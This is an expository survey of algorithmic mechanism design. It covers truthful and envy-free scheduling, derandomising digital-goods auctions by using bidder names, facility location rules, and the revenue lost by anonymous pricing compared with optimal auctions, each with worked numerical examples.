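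On related machines, truthful mechanisms can achieve the optimal makespan, but requiring envy-freeness as well worsens the best possible guarantee. *Lower Bound for Envy-Free and Truthful Makespan Approximation on Related Machines* (2011) proves that any deterministic mechanism that is truthful, envy-free, individually rational and anonymous has an approximation ratio of at least 2 − 1/n. The best upper bound in the paper is n, achieved by VCG, and the paper leaves open whether any truthful and envy-free mechanism can do better.

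## Can names replace randomness in a revenue-seeking auction?

Names do not improve the worst case in scheduling, but they matter a great deal to a seller who wants revenue from something she can copy for free. An auction that uses neither names nor randomness may earn only a tiny fraction of what a single well-chosen price would have earned. With names, she can guarantee about a quarter of that amount, minus at most the highest bid, still without randomness.

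### Selling copies without a prior

Goldberg and colleagues study the sale of digital goods, such as films and songs. The seller can make any number of copies at no cost, and each of n bidders wants one. She has no prior, so she knows nothing about the bidders' values until they bid. She may number the bidders from 1 to n, but she can't use the numbers to predict who will pay more, as she could if she had a separate prior for each bidder.

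No auction earns the most on every list of bids. A seller could design one that charges everybody her full value on one particular list, but it would do badly on others. Goldberg and colleagues therefore compare an auction's revenue with the best single price in hindsight. If b(k) is the kth highest bid, the benchmark is

OPT = max over k of k · b(k).

With bids of 90, 70 and 40, a price of 90 earns 90, a price of 70 earns 140 and a price of 40 earns 120, so OPT is 140. This benchmark is demanding because, if all the values came from one distribution that the seller knew, her best auction would offer everyone the same price, and that price can't earn more than OPT on any list of bids. An auction that guarantees a third of OPT on every list therefore earns at least a third of the best possible average revenue, whatever the distribution.

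As with a single item, a deterministic auction is truthful exactly when it offers each bidder a price that depends only on the others' bids. An anonymous auction uses the same pricing formula for everyone. Because there is a copy for every bidder, ties cause no difficulty and the full definition of anonymity applies.

### Offering the right prices to the wrong bidders

One obvious anonymous auction offers each bidder a copy at the price that would earn the most from all the others. Aggarwal and colleagues show how it can fail with 100 bidders, ten of whom value a copy at 10 and ninety at 1. A fixed price of either 1 or 10 would earn 100. But each bidder with a value of 10 faces nine others at 10 and ninety at 1. A price of 1 would earn 99 from them and a price of 10 only 90, so the auction offers her a price of 1. Each bidder with a value of 1 faces ten bidders at 10 and 89 at 1, so the auction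 offers her a price of 10, which she refuses. The total revenue is 10.

The failure disappears if a single bidder's value changes:

| Bidders at 10 | Bidders at 1 | Price for those at 10 | Price for those at 1 | Revenue | OPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 91 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 11 | 89 | 10 | 10 | 110 | 110 |

Such lists are rare if values are random. Ilya Segal showed that when values come independently from one distribution with a bounded range, this auction's revenue approaches the optimum as the number of bidders grows. But a seller without a prior has no reason to assume the values are random in this way.

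### Why every anonymous rule has a bad list

Goldberg and colleagues proved that every deterministic, truthful and anonymous auction has a list like the one in the middle row. Aggarwal and colleagues adapted the theorem to a looser standard, which lets the auction fall short of OPT by a constant factor β plus a fixed multiple γ of the highest possible bid, h. Some allowance of this kind is necessary because if one bidder's value is a million and everyone else's is 1, no truthful auction can reliably find the price of a million, even with a lottery.

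The proof considers only lists in which every bid is either 1 or h.

1. Since the auction is anonymous, the price it offers a bidder depends only on how many of the other bids are h. Call this price f(k) when there are k of them.
2. If f(0) is above 1, the auction sells nothing when everyone bids 1. If f(n − 1) is at most 1, it earns at most n when everyone bids h, although OPT is then hn. Suppose that it avoids both mistakes.
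3. As k rises from 0 to n − 1, the price must at some point jump from at most 1 to more than 1. Let k* be the first k at which it is above 1, so that f(k* − 1) ≤ 1 and f(k*) > 1.
4. Take a list with exactly k* high bids. Each low bidder faces k* high bids, so her price is above 1 and she refuses. Each high bidder faces only k* − 1, so she pays at most 1. The auction earns at most k*.

A fixed price of h would have earned hk*, so the auction falls short by a factor of at least h. The additive allowance does not save it. OPT is at least n as well as at least hk*, so it is at least (hk* + n)/2. If h is greater than 2β and n is greater than 2βγh, then

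OPT/β − γh ≥ hk*/(2β) + n/(2β) − γh > k*.

The same inequality applies to the two mistakes in step 2, with k* replaced by 0 and n. For example, with 100 bidders who each have a value of 1 or 10, every auction of this kind earns less than OPT/4 − 10 on some list.

### What a coin can do

A lottery avoids the sudden jump. In a *random-sampling* auction, the seller tosses a coin for each bidder to split them into two groups, finds the single price that would raise the most revenue from each group, and offers it to the other group. Suppose the ten high bidders split six to four and the low bidders split evenly. The best price is 10 for the group with six high bidders and 1 for the group with four. The seller swaps these prices, so the first group buys 51 copies at 1 each and the second buys four copies at 10 each, for a total of 91.

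To allow for a single enormous bid, much of this literature replaces OPT with the most a single price could earn while selling at least two copies. Against that benchmark, *On Random Sampling Auctions for Digital Goods* (Alaei, Malekian and Srinivasan, 2013) proves that random sampling has a ratio of at most 4 if at least six bids reach the best price, and at most 4.68 otherwise. Goldberg and colleagues showed that no truthful auction can have a ratio below 2.42. Andrew Goldberg and Jason Hartline found an anonymous auction that achieves a constant ratio with only one coin toss.

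Replacing the coin with a fixed list of names does not work. Suppose the seller always puts bidders 1 to 50 in one group and bidders 51 to 100 in the other. If the first fifty bid 10 and the rest bid 1, the first group pays 1 each and the second refuses to pay 10. The seller earns 50 when she could have earned 500. Standard methods for removing randomness from an algorithm do not work either. An ordinary algorithm can try both heads and tails and keep the better result, but if an auction did this, a bidder's own bid would affect her price.

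### A puzzle about hats

Aggarwal and colleagues found a better way to use names by studying a puzzle. Each of n players wears a hat in one of k colours and sees every hat but her own. The players may agree on a strategy beforehand, but must then guess their own colours simultaneously, without communicating. They win if, for each colour, at least 1/k of the players wearing it, rounded down, guess correctly. Each player is in the same position as a seller who must set a bidder's price using every bid but hers.

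Random guessing achieves the goal on average. If all players instead use the same strategy, based only on how many hats of each colour they see, it fails for the same reason as anonymous pricing. With two colours and at least three players, every such strategy has an assignment of hat colours for which all the guesses are wrong.

However, players can use different strategies. Suppose Ana and Ben each wear a red or a blue hat. Ana guesses that her hat matches Ben's, and Ben guesses that his differs from Ana's. Then one of them is right whatever the colors. If both used the same strategy, both would be wrong for some pair of hats.

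For more players and colours, Aggarwal and colleagues turn the puzzle into a network of pipes.

1. On the left, draw a point for each *view*, which consists of a player and the hats she sees on the others.
2. On the right, draw a point for each combination of a colour and a complete list of hats.
3. From each view, draw one pipe for each colour that the player's own hat might have. The red pipe leads to the point for red in the complete list where her hat is red.
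4. Pump one unit of water into each view. If all of it flows down the red pipe, the player guesses red when she has that view.

For a given list, the amount of water reaching the point for red equals the number of players in red hats who guess correctly. Random guessing corresponds to sending 1/k of each unit down each pipe. With two colours and ten red hats, the point for red receives 10 × ½ = 5 units, as the puzzle requires.

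A classical theorem about networks guarantees that if all the limits on the flow are whole numbers and some flow satisfies them, then some whole-number flow does too. Such a flow cannot split a unit, so all the water from each view goes down one pipe, and every player makes a definite guess. The players still win, because the whole-number flow delivers the required amount to every point. A player's guess can depend on who she is as well as on the hats she sees, so the strategy can use the players' names.

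When every bid is 1 or 10, this solves the seller's problem directly. She treats the two values as colours and offers each bidder the value that the strategy guesses for that bidder. In the example with ten high bidders, at least five of them pay 10, the other high bidders pay at least 1, and at least 45 of the low bidders pay 1. The revenue is at least 50 + 5 + 45 = 100.

### From hats to any auction

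Bids usually take many values, and a seller can earn money from a bidder without guessing her value exactly. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore round each bid down to a power of two and treat the result as its colour. They then modify the randomised auction so that it earns enough even if they count only sales priced at the bidder's rounded bid.

Suppose the original auction would offer Ana a copy for 50. The largest power of two below 50 is 32, so the modified auction offers her a copy for 32 with probability ½, for 64 with probability ¼, for 128 with probability ⅛, and so on. Her value of 90 rounds down to 64, and a sale at that price brings in 64 × ¼ = 16 on average. If her value were between 32 and 64, a sale at 32 would also bring in 32 × ½ = 16 on average. In general, if 2^m is the largest power of two below the original price, the average is always 2^m/2. The original price is below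 2 · 2^m, so this average is at least a quarter of it.

The seller now builds the network with these probabilities in place of 1/k. A whole-number flow gives each bidder a definite price. Rounding the flow costs at most one sale at each power of two up to h, and 1 + 2 + 4 + … + h is less than 2h. So for every truthful randomised auction with average revenue R on a list of bids, there is a deterministic, truthful, name-dependent auction that earns at least

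R/4 − 2h

on the same list. In the 2005 version of the paper, Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that asymmetry was "nearly as powerful as randomization" in problems of this kind.

The network is too large to use in practice. With 100 bidders and only two possible values, it has 100 × 2⁹⁹ views, or about 6 × 10³¹. The natural way of finding the prices takes time that grows exponentially with the number of bidders.

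### A version that a computer can run

Aggarwal and colleagues also give an explicit auction that a computer can run quickly. It removes the coin from Goldberg and Hartline's one-coin auction.

The auction starts from a method for raising a target revenue R. The method finds the largest k for which the k highest bidders each bid at least R/k, and charges each of them that price. With bids of 90, 70 and 40, all three bidders pay 40 if the target is 120, but only the top two pay, at 65 each, if it is 130. For a fixed target, the method is truthful and raises the full amount whenever R is at most OPT.

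The seller cannot set R equal to OPT, because each bidder's own bid would influence the price that bidder is offered. She has to estimate OPT separately for each bidder from the other bids. To make the estimates agree, she doubles each one and rounds it down, either to an even power of two (1, 4, 16, 64, …) or to an odd one (2, 8, 32, 128, …). If at least two bidders would buy at the best single price, one of these two roundings always gives everyone the same target, between half of OPT and OPT. Which rounding works depends on OPT, so she uses each one for half of the bidders.

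The seller needs names for this division because both halves must contain about the same number of high bidders whatever the bids are. For each bidder, she pretends that the bidder's bid is the highest, then counts the swaps of neighbouring bids needed to sort the list from highest to lowest. She uses the even powers if the count is even and the odd powers otherwise.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are bidders 1, 2 and 3, and bid 90, 70 and 40. With Ana's bid raised to the top, the list is already sorted, so her number is 0. Ben's bid needs one swap to reach the front and Chloe's needs two. These numbers are even, odd and even, and they always alternate down the ranking because each bid has to move one place further than the bid ranked just above it. If Ana and Ben exchange bids, Ben's number is still 1, although he now has the highest bid. The same bid of 90 gives Ana an even number and Ben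 an odd one, so the rule is name-dependent.

In the example with 100 bidders, each estimate of OPT is 99 or 100. Doubling and rounding gives a target of 64 with even powers and 128 with odd ones. Fifty bidders face the target of 64. All 100 bidders could share it at a price of 0.64, so each of the fifty pays 0.64. The other fifty face the target of 128, which no group can afford, so they get nothing. The auction earns 32, which is well below 100 but more than the 10 that the anonymous auction earned. It earns at least OPT/4 − h on every list of bids, which no deterministic anonymous auction can do for 100 bidders with values of 1 or 10.

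### How much of the loss is avoidable?

A deterministic auction can avoid the factor-of-four loss. Ben-Zwi, Newman and Wolfovitz (2009), in *A New Derandomization of Auctions*, proved that every randomised auction has a deterministic counterpart whose revenue falls short of the original average by at most an additive term of order h√(n ln(hn)). If a million bidders have values between 1 and 10, this expression is about 40,000, while OPT is at least a million. With 100 such bidders it is about 260, which can be more than the entire revenue, so the result is useful only for large sales. Like the general construction of Aggarwal and colleagues, this one takes too long to compute.

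When there are only two possible values, 1 and h, names can replace randomness almost perfectly. In *Optimal Bi-Valued Auctions*, Ben-Zwi and Newman (2011) start with a lottery in which the chance of being offered the higher price rises gradually, so the price doesn't jump suddenly. With 100 bidders and values of 1 and 10, a bidder is always offered 1 if at most ten others bid high. The chance that she is offered 10 is about 30% if eleven others bid high, 58% if twelve do, 83% if thirteen do and 100% if more do. They then use the bidders' numbers to divide the two prices among bidders with the same value, in nearly the same proportions as the lottery. The resulting deterministic auction runs quickly and earns OPT minus an amount of order √(nh).

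No truthful auction can improve on that order of loss, even with a lottery. Suppose each of n bidders independently has value h with probability 1/h and value 1 otherwise. A price of 1 earns 1 from each bidder, and a price of h earns h × 1/h = 1 on average, so no truthful auction earns more than n on average. The best price in hindsight earns more because it is chosen after the number of high bidders is known. With 100 bidders and values of 1 and 10, it earns about 112 on average, compared with at most 100 for a truthful auction.

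Randomised auctions still have the advantage that they can guarantee a constant fraction of the benchmark that requires at least two sales, with no additive loss. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that no deterministic auction can do this, even if it uses names.

Suppose everyone bids 1 except Ana, whose bid is very large. The best price that sells at least two copies is 1, so the auction must sell to a good share of the others at about that price. If we consider enough possible bids for Ana, each far larger than the one before, some bidder, say Ben, must get a price of about 1 at two of them. Now suppose Ben bids even more than Ana's larger bid. Each bidder's price depends only on the others' bids, so Ben's price stays at about 1, and any large revenue has to come from Ana. Her price is also the same at both of her bids. If it is low enough for her to buy at the smaller bid, it is a tiny fraction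 of the larger one. If it is higher, she won't buy at the smaller bid. In either case, the seller loses nearly all the possible revenue at one of her two bids.

### Equal bids, unequal treatment

Aggarwal and colleagues replace randomness with explicit price discrimination, which they call "often undesirable" because it encourages bidders to misrepresent their identities. In the example with 100 bidders, five of those who bid 10 get a copy for 0.64, and the other five cannot buy one at any price. Because the auction is truthful, those five have no reason to lie about their values, but they would gladly swap bidder numbers with the winners. A bidder could also open a second account and place a bid that ranks next to her first. Since the results alternate, one of her bids would face the even powers and the other the odd ones.

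The seller can restore anonymity by shuffling the bidders' numbers at random before the auction. Her revenue guarantee still holds for every possible shuffle, which most randomised auctions cannot offer. But bidders must then trust the shuffle, and five of the high bidders still do not get a copy.

### Placing facilities on a line

Anonymous deterministic rules also fail badly in a problem without payments. People report where they live along a road, and a town builds K identical facilities, such as clinics. Each person wants a facility nearby, and the town wants to minimise the total distance between people and their nearest facility. For one facility, building at the median address is anonymous, truthful and optimal.

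Fotakis and Tzamos (2012), in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games*, found that with two facilities and at least five people, only two kinds of deterministic truthful rule have a finite ratio. One is anonymous, builds at the two outermost addresses, and has a ratio of n − 2. The other has a dictator, a named person who always gets a facility at her own address. The best-known rule with a dictator has a ratio of n − 1. They also proved that no deterministic truthful rule can have a ratio below n − 2, so names do not help with two facilities.

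Fotakis and Tzamos proved that with three or more facilities, no deterministic, truthful and anonymous rule has a finite ratio, even if there is only one more person than facilities. Suppose there are three facilities. Ana and Ben live far apart. Chloe and a fourth person, Dan, live close together a very long way beyond Ben, with Dan at the far end. A rule with a finite ratio must give Ana and Ben a facility each and make Chloe and Dan share the third. Suppose it builds the shared facility at Dan's address.

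1. Chloe cannot get a facility at her own address by reporting it, so there is a stretch of road around her where no report of hers would bring one. Move her towards Ben, to a point just inside the near end of that stretch. Truthfulness requires a facility at the end of the stretch, since that is the closest place she can obtain.
2. Move Dan to the end of the stretch. He could get a facility there by reporting his old address, so by truthfulness he must also get one when he reports the new address.
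3. Chloe and Dan are neighbours again, but Chloe now lives further out. The rule originally built at the address of the outer neighbour. Truthfulness implies that it continues to do so as the pair moves closer to Ben, provided that the same person stays on the outside. **Anonymity** extends this to Chloe, so she must have a facility too.
4. Chloe and Dan now have two facilities between them, and Ana and Ben must share the third. The total distance is enormous, although the best possible total is almost zero.

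The argument uses anonymity only in step 3. A rule that favoured Dan by name would build at his address whichever side of Chloe he lived on, so the contradiction would not arise. This does not show that such a rule could have a finite ratio on every list of addresses. Fotakis and Tzamos rule out name-dependent rules in a different setting, with two facilities and three people who live along three roads that meet at a point.

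Later work sometimes overstates the result for the line. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location with Capacity Limits* (2020) attributes to Fotakis and Tzamos a theorem about all deterministic truthful rules, but their theorem covers only anonymous ones. Fotakis (2022) includes the anonymity condition when summarising the field in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Multiple Facility Location Games*, as do Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021) in *Strategyproof Facility Location in Perturbation Stable Instances*. The 2021 paper shows that the impossibility persists even if people live in fairly distinct clusters. If the clusters are distinct enough, building at the second address from the right in each cluster is a deterministic, anonymous and truthful rule with a ratio of (n − 2)/2.

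Lotteries are known to help on every list of addresses. Fotakis and Tzamos give a randomised truthful mechanism for any number K of facilities, with an approximation ratio of at most n. It covers all the addresses with K equally long stretches of road, as short as possible, and builds a facility at one end of each. A coin toss decides whether the chosen ends alternate starting from the left or from the right, so each person's average distance to the nearest facility is half the length of a stretch.

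*Anchoring for Truthfulness* (Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) lowered the ratio for three facilities to 8, using a mechanism that the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol discovered and proved truthful in expectation. The mechanism places one facility at the address of a randomly drawn person. It then draws a pair of addresses for the other two, with probability proportional to the pair's weight, which is the product of the gaps between neighbouring facilities. If people live at 0, 1, 4 and 7 km and the first draw is 0, the pair 4 and 7 has a weight of 4 × 3 = 12, the pair 1 and 7 has 1 × 6 = 6, and the pair 1 and 4 has 1 × 3 = 3. The method is not truthful with four or more facilities.

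| Problem | Deterministic and anonymous | Deterministic with names | Lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One facility on a line | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two facilities on a line, n ≥ 5 | n − 2 | n − 2 | At most 4 |
| Three facilities on a line | No finite ratio | Unknown | At most 8 |
| Two facilities, three roads that meet | No finite ratio | No finite ratio | At most 4 |

For three or more facilities on a line, randomized rules are provably better than deterministic anonymous ones, but it is not known whether names could replace randomness. Finding a deterministic name-dependent rule with a finite ratio would show that such rules can outperform anonymous ones here, as they do in the digital-goods auction, while proving that none exists would show that names are no more useful here than in scheduling.

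## How much revenue is lost by treating different buyers alike?

In the digital-goods auctions above, the seller knew nothing about the bidders, so she could use their names only in place of a coin toss. Names are more valuable to a seller who has a separate prior for each buyer, perhaps from records of past purchases, because the auction that earns her the most on average treats buyers differently. If she has a single item, she can earn at least 38% of that auction's average revenue by charging everyone the same well-chosen price, provided the buyers' values are independent and their priors are regular. Her loss from charging everyone the same price can grow without limit if she has many copies to sell.

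### Myerson's auction when buyers differ

When buyers' priors differ, so do the formulas for their virtual values, and the highest bidder may not have the highest virtual value. Buyer i's virtual value φ_i(v) is the net revenue gained by lowering her price from just above v to v, divided by the probability that this adds a sale. The lower price adds a sale when her value is v, but brings in slightly less when her value is higher.

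With regular priors, Myerson's auction still gives the item to the buyer with the highest virtual value, or to nobody if all are negative. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. The seller has to know who made each bid, since equal bids from two buyers can have different virtual values. Suppose again that Ana's value is uniform between 0 and 100 and Ben's between 0 and 40, but that there is only one painting. Their virtual values are 2v − 100 and 2v − 40, so Ana's reserve price is 50 and Ben's is 20. If both meet their reserve prices, Ben wins unless Ana outbids him by more than 30.

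| Ana's bid | Ben's bid | Ana's virtual value | Ben's virtual value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 35 | 80 | 30 | Ana wins, pays 65 |
| 60 | 35 | 20 | 30 | Ben wins, pays 30 |
| 45 | 15 | −10 | −10 | The seller keeps the painting |

In a plain second-price auction, Ana would win and pay 35 whether she bid 90 or 60. Myerson's auction favors Ben, so Ana pays more when she wins, but Ben sometimes gets the painting even though Ana values it more.

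This auction earns about 30.7 on average. The best anonymous reserve price is 50, which excludes Ben and earns 25, or 18% less. The seller can recover most of the difference without any bidding by offering the painting to Ana for 55 and then, if Ana refuses, to Ben for 20, which earns 30.25.

### An example where names double the revenue

The loss can be much larger than 18%. Suppose the painting is worth exactly 1 to Ana, while Ben values it at 100 with probability 1/100 and otherwise at 0. A seller who uses names offers it to Ben first, for 100. He accepts one time in a hundred, which brings in 1 on average. The other 99 times, she sells it to Ana for 1. Her average revenue is 1 + 0.99 = 1.99.

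If she has to charge both the same price, she can charge 1 and always sell, or charge 100 and sell only to Ben. Either way she earns 1 on average. Prices in between earn less, because Ana refuses them and Ben is no more likely to buy. A second-price auction with an anonymous reserve price does no better. With a reserve price of 1, Ben wins whenever he values the painting at 100, but he pays only 1 because Ana is his only rival. If we replace 100 with a larger number n, and 1/100 with 1/n, the revenue from using names approaches twice the revenue without them as n grows.

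Ben's prior in this example is not regular, but we can make it regular without changing the seller's revenue with or without names. Let R(q) be the seller's average revenue from posting the price that a buyer accepts with probability q. A prior is regular exactly when this *revenue curve* is concave, so that it never bends upwards. Ben's curve rises to 1 at q = 1/100 and then drops to zero, because he never buys more often than that at any positive price. Suppose instead that for every price p from 1 to 100, Ben would pay p with probability 1/p. His curve then stays at 1 from q = 1/100 to q = 1, so his prior is regular. The seller still earns 1.99 with names and 1 without them. Jason Hartline and Tim Roughgarden gave essentially this example in 2009.

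### The ex ante relaxation

Hartline and Roughgarden also proved that with regular priors, the best anonymous reserve price earns at least a quarter of what Myerson's auction earns, so the worst-case factor was known to be between 2 and 4. *Optimal Auctions vs. Anonymous Pricing* (Alaei, Hartline and colleagues, 2015) lowered the upper limit by studying a simpler anonymous mechanism, a posted price at which the first willing buyer gets the item. An auction with a reserve at that price earns at least as much, because competition can only raise the price, so any revenue guarantee for the posted price also holds for the reserve price.

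Myerson's revenue is hard to compare with a posted price directly, because it depends on every detail of the priors. Alaei and colleagues replaced it with a more generous benchmark, the *ex ante relaxation*. Here the seller may sometimes sell more than one item, as long as she sells at most one on average. If buyer i buys with probability q_i, the benchmark is

max Σ R_i(q_i), subject to Σ q_i ≤ 1.

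No auction for one item can earn more than this benchmark. The buyers' chances of winning add up to at most 1, and if a buyer's prior is regular, no way of selling to her with probability q earns more than posting the price she accepts with probability q. With their uniform priors, Ana would accept a price of 50 half the time and Ben would accept a price of 20 half the time, so the benchmark is 25 + 10 = 35. Myerson's auction earns only 30.7, because both would accept a quarter of the time and there is only one painting.

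The benchmark uses a single point on each buyer's revenue curve, so Alaei and colleagues could search for the worst case by fixing those points and making the rest of each curve as low as possible. A concave curve cannot go below the straight lines that join its fixed point to zero revenue at q = 0 and q = 1, so the lowest possible curve is a triangle. A buyer with a triangular curve is less likely to accept any other price than a regular buyer whose curve passes through the same point. Triangular curves therefore reduce the revenue from the best single price without changing the benchmark.

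If the triangle peaks at a price v, which the buyer accepts with probability q, her chance of accepting a lower price p is

1/(1 + p(1 − q)/(vq)).

For example, a buyer who pays 100 with probability 1% would pay 10 with probability about 9% and 1 with probability about 50%.

In the worst case there are infinitely many triangular buyers. One has a vanishing chance of an enormous value and contributes 1 to the benchmark. Each of the others has a tiny chance of accepting her peak price. Alaei and colleagues choose these chances so that no single price earns more than 1. The buyers whose peak prices are at least p then contribute a total of

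V(p) = p · ln(p²/(p² − 1)).

Adding buyers with lower and lower peak prices raises this total until the seller sells one item on average, which happens when p is about 1.13. At that price, 1 + V(p) equals e, about 2.718. An anonymous price therefore always earns at least 1/e of the benchmark, or about 37%, and no higher guarantee is possible.

### The exact loss from a single price

On those worst-case priors, Myerson's auction earns only about 2.23 times as much as the best single price, so a factor of e is too pessimistic for a comparison with a real auction. Jin, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Tight Revenue Gaps among Simple Mechanisms*, compared a single price with personal prices offered to one buyer after another, and found a worst-case factor of about 2.62. Jin, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Tight Approximation Ratio of Anonymous Pricing*, then proved that the factor is the same for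 Myerson's auction. It is

2 + ∫ (1 − e^(−Q(x))) dx, from x = 1 to ∞,

where Q(x) = ln(x²/(x² − 1)) − ½ · Σ 1/(k² x^(2k)), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

We can read this formula as the seller's average revenue from infinitely many triangular buyers when the best single price earns 1. As before, the buyer with the rare enormous value contributes 1. Otherwise, the item always sells for at least 1, which contributes another 1. Q(x) is the average number of buyers who would pay a peak price of x or more, so 1 − e^(−Q(x)) is the chance that the item sells for at least x. The integral adds the revenue from the part of the sale price above 1, which is about 0.62.

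The loss from using an anonymous reserve price is also at most a factor of 2.62, but in this case the true limit may be lower. For almost a decade, researchers widely believed that it was 2. Jin and colleagues disproved this with a three-buyer example. The first buyer has a tiny chance of an enormous value, the second values the item at 1.57 with probability 41% and at less otherwise, and the third always values it at 0.84. Offering the item to each buyer in that order, at a price equal to the buyer's highest possible value, earns about 1 + 0.64 + 0.50 = 2.14, while no anonymous reserve price earns more than 1. Adding a fourth buyer raises the factor to 2.16. *Beyond Regularity* (Feng and Jin, 2024) still lists the exact factor as an open problem, with a range equivalent to 2.16 to 2.62.

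| Comparison for one item, regular priors | Worst-case factor, different priors | Worst-case factor, identical priors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Myerson's auction against an anonymous reserve price | Between 2.16 and 2.62 | 1 |
| Myerson's auction against an anonymous posted price | 2.62 | 1.58 |
| Personal posted prices against an anonymous posted price | 2.62 | 1.58 |
| Anonymous reserve price against an anonymous posted price | 1.64 | 1.58 |

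When buyers have different priors, switching from a single posted price to personal prices can raise revenue more in the worst case than switching to an auction with a single reserve price. *Optimal Pricing For MHR and λ-Regular Distributions* (2018) proves that a single posted price is nearly optimal for many buyers with identical priors, if the prior meets natural conditions. With n buyers, the ratio of the optimal revenue to the revenue from a posted price is 1 + O(ln ln n/ln n).

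### What happens without regularity

If priors need not be regular, the worst-case factor is n, the number of buyers. It can't be larger because the seller can take the personal price that would earn the most from any one buyer and charge it to everybody. This earns at least 1/n of what she could get from all the buyers separately.

The factor can get close to n. Suppose three buyers value the painting at 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 with probabilities 1/100, 1/10,000 and 1/1,000,000 respectively, and at zero otherwise. The seller earns almost 3 on average if she offers each buyer a price equal to his possible nonzero value, starting with the highest, but at most about 1.01 if she charges all three the same price.

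Regularity rules out such buyers, because someone who might pay a huge sum must also be fairly likely to pay a moderate one. If the second and third buyers had regular priors but kept their chances of paying 10,000 and 1,000,000 respectively, each would accept a price of 100 with probability at least 0.99%. Charging everybody 100 would then earn at least 2.95.

Many ordinary priors are irregular, however. Feng and Jin give an example in which a buyer would pay p with probability 1/p for every p above 2, and never values the item at less than 2. They propose a weaker condition, *quasi-regularity*, which requires only that the average virtual value of all values up to v rise with v, not the virtual value at every point. The factor of 2.62 between personal prices and a single price still holds under this condition. They also prove that a single price loses at most a factor of 3.61 against Myerson's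 auction, and conjecture that the true factor is also 2.62.

### Buyers with budgets or spending targets

The results so far assume that a buyer cares only about her value minus her payment and can afford whatever she is willing to pay. *Optimal Auctions vs. Anonymous Pricing* (Feng, Hartline and Li, 2019) drops this assumption. If buyers have regular priors and budgets that the seller knows, a single price still earns at least 1/e of the optimum, or about 37%, provided that a buyer who cannot afford the item may pay part of the price for a proportional chance of getting it. If the budgets are private, a single price earns at least 1/(3e) of the optimum, or about 12%, under a condition on how budgets vary. Economists have no general formula for the best auction when several different buyers have budgets, which makes a simple price with a guarantee more attractive.

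Many online advertisers use automated bidders that try to win as much value as possible while keeping their average return on spending above a target. Suppose such an advertiser's value for a slot is uniform between 0 and 100, and she wants her total value to be at least her total spending. At a price of 60, she buys whenever her value is above 20, because values between 20 and 100 average 60. An ordinary buyer would buy only when her value was above 60.

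*Revenue Guarantee of Anonymous Pricing for Mixed Bidders* (Jiang and Skoulakis, 2026) proves that such an advertiser responds to posted prices exactly as an ordinary buyer with some regular prior would. In this example, she behaves like a buyer whose value is uniform between 50 and 100. A single price therefore earns at least 1/e of the optimal revenue even when both kinds of buyer compete, and in some cases it earns no more than 1/2.62. The paper also shows that turning a posted price into the reserve price of an auction never lowers revenue with ordinary buyers, but with these advertisers a first-price auction sometimes earns less than the posted price alone.

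### How much the seller has to know

Myerson's auction requires the seller to know each buyer's prior and to match each bid with the right one. With a posted price, the item sells whenever the highest value among the buyers is at least the price. So to choose the best posted price, she only needs to know how that highest value is distributed, which she can estimate from a record of past values without names.

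Even a record of one earlier group of buyers can help the seller set a price. Feng and Jin show that if the group had the same priors as the current buyers and she sets the price to the highest value in it, she earns on average at least half as much as with the best anonymous reserve price. Alternatively, she can add a suitable extra buyer with the same prior as one of the existing buyers. A second-price auction with no reserve price then earns at least as much as the best anonymous reserve price did without the extra buyer.

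A seller who has run second-price auctions may have recorded only the prices, which are the second-highest values. *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information* (2026) shows that, under a regularity condition, a second-price auction with a reserve price then guarantees the most revenue, whatever priors produced those records. Anonymity costs this seller no revenue, because her records give her no reason to treat bidders differently. The guarantee holds even if she doesn't know how many bidders will come.

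### From one item to many copies

A single price performs much worse when the seller has many copies and each buyer wants one. Jin and Li (2026), in *Anonymous Pricing in Large Markets*, illustrate this with k copies and k buyers, where buyer i values a copy at exactly 1/i. A seller who can set a different price for each buyer charges them their full values and earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, which is about 5.19 when k is 100. If the seller must offer everyone the same price, a price of 1/i sells i copies, so the revenue is 1 for any i from 1 to k.

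The sum grows like the logarithm of k. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Tight Revenue Gaps among Multi-Unit Mechanisms*, prove that with regular priors the loss is at most of order log k, whether the seller uses an anonymous posted price or an auction with an anonymous reserve price. The choice between prices and auctions matters less as k grows. Myerson's auction earns only about 1 + c/√k times as much as personal prices, for some constant c, and the same is true of an auction with an anonymous reserve price compared with an anonymous posted price. They note that this fits business practice, where auctions are rare and price discrimination is common.

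To see why one item is different, suppose the best single price earns 1, and consider what the seller could gain from personal prices above and below 1.

Regularity limits the gain from charging a buyer her own price above 1. If she would pay 100 with probability 1%, she would pay 10 with probability at least 9%, so a price of 10 earns at least 0.9 in expectation, compared with 1 at a price of 100. A moderate price for everybody therefore captures much of the revenue from rare, high values, whether there is one item or many.

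How much revenue personal prices below 1 can add depends on how many copies the seller has. About ten buyers may be willing to pay at least 1/10, about twenty at least 1/20, and so on, without any single price earning more than 1. If the seller has enough copies, she can sell to all these buyers at personal prices, and the extra revenue from prices between 1/k and 1 adds up to about log k. If she has only one item, she can sell to only one buyer, so prices below 1 add at most 1 to her revenue.

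In the example with values of 1/i, the loss arises because a few buyers provide much of the optimal revenue. With 100 copies, the first buyer alone provides 19% of it. Jin and Li study large markets, where each buyer's share is close to zero. In these markets, with regular or quasi-regular priors, the worst-case factor for a single price is about 2.47 for one item and approaches 2 as the number of copies grows. A shop with thousands of small customers therefore risks far less by charging one price than a firm that depends on a few large clients.

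### Recognising buyers by the other bids

An anonymous mechanism more elaborate than a posted price or a reserve price can earn the full 1.99 in the example where Ana values the painting at exactly 1 and Ben values it at 100 or 0. The seller offers a bidder the painting for 100 if the other bid is 1, offers it for 1 if the other bid is 0, and otherwise makes no offer. When one bidder bids 1, the seller can infer that the other is Ben. The auction is truthful because each bidder's offer depends only on the other's bid, and it is anonymous because the same rule applies to both.

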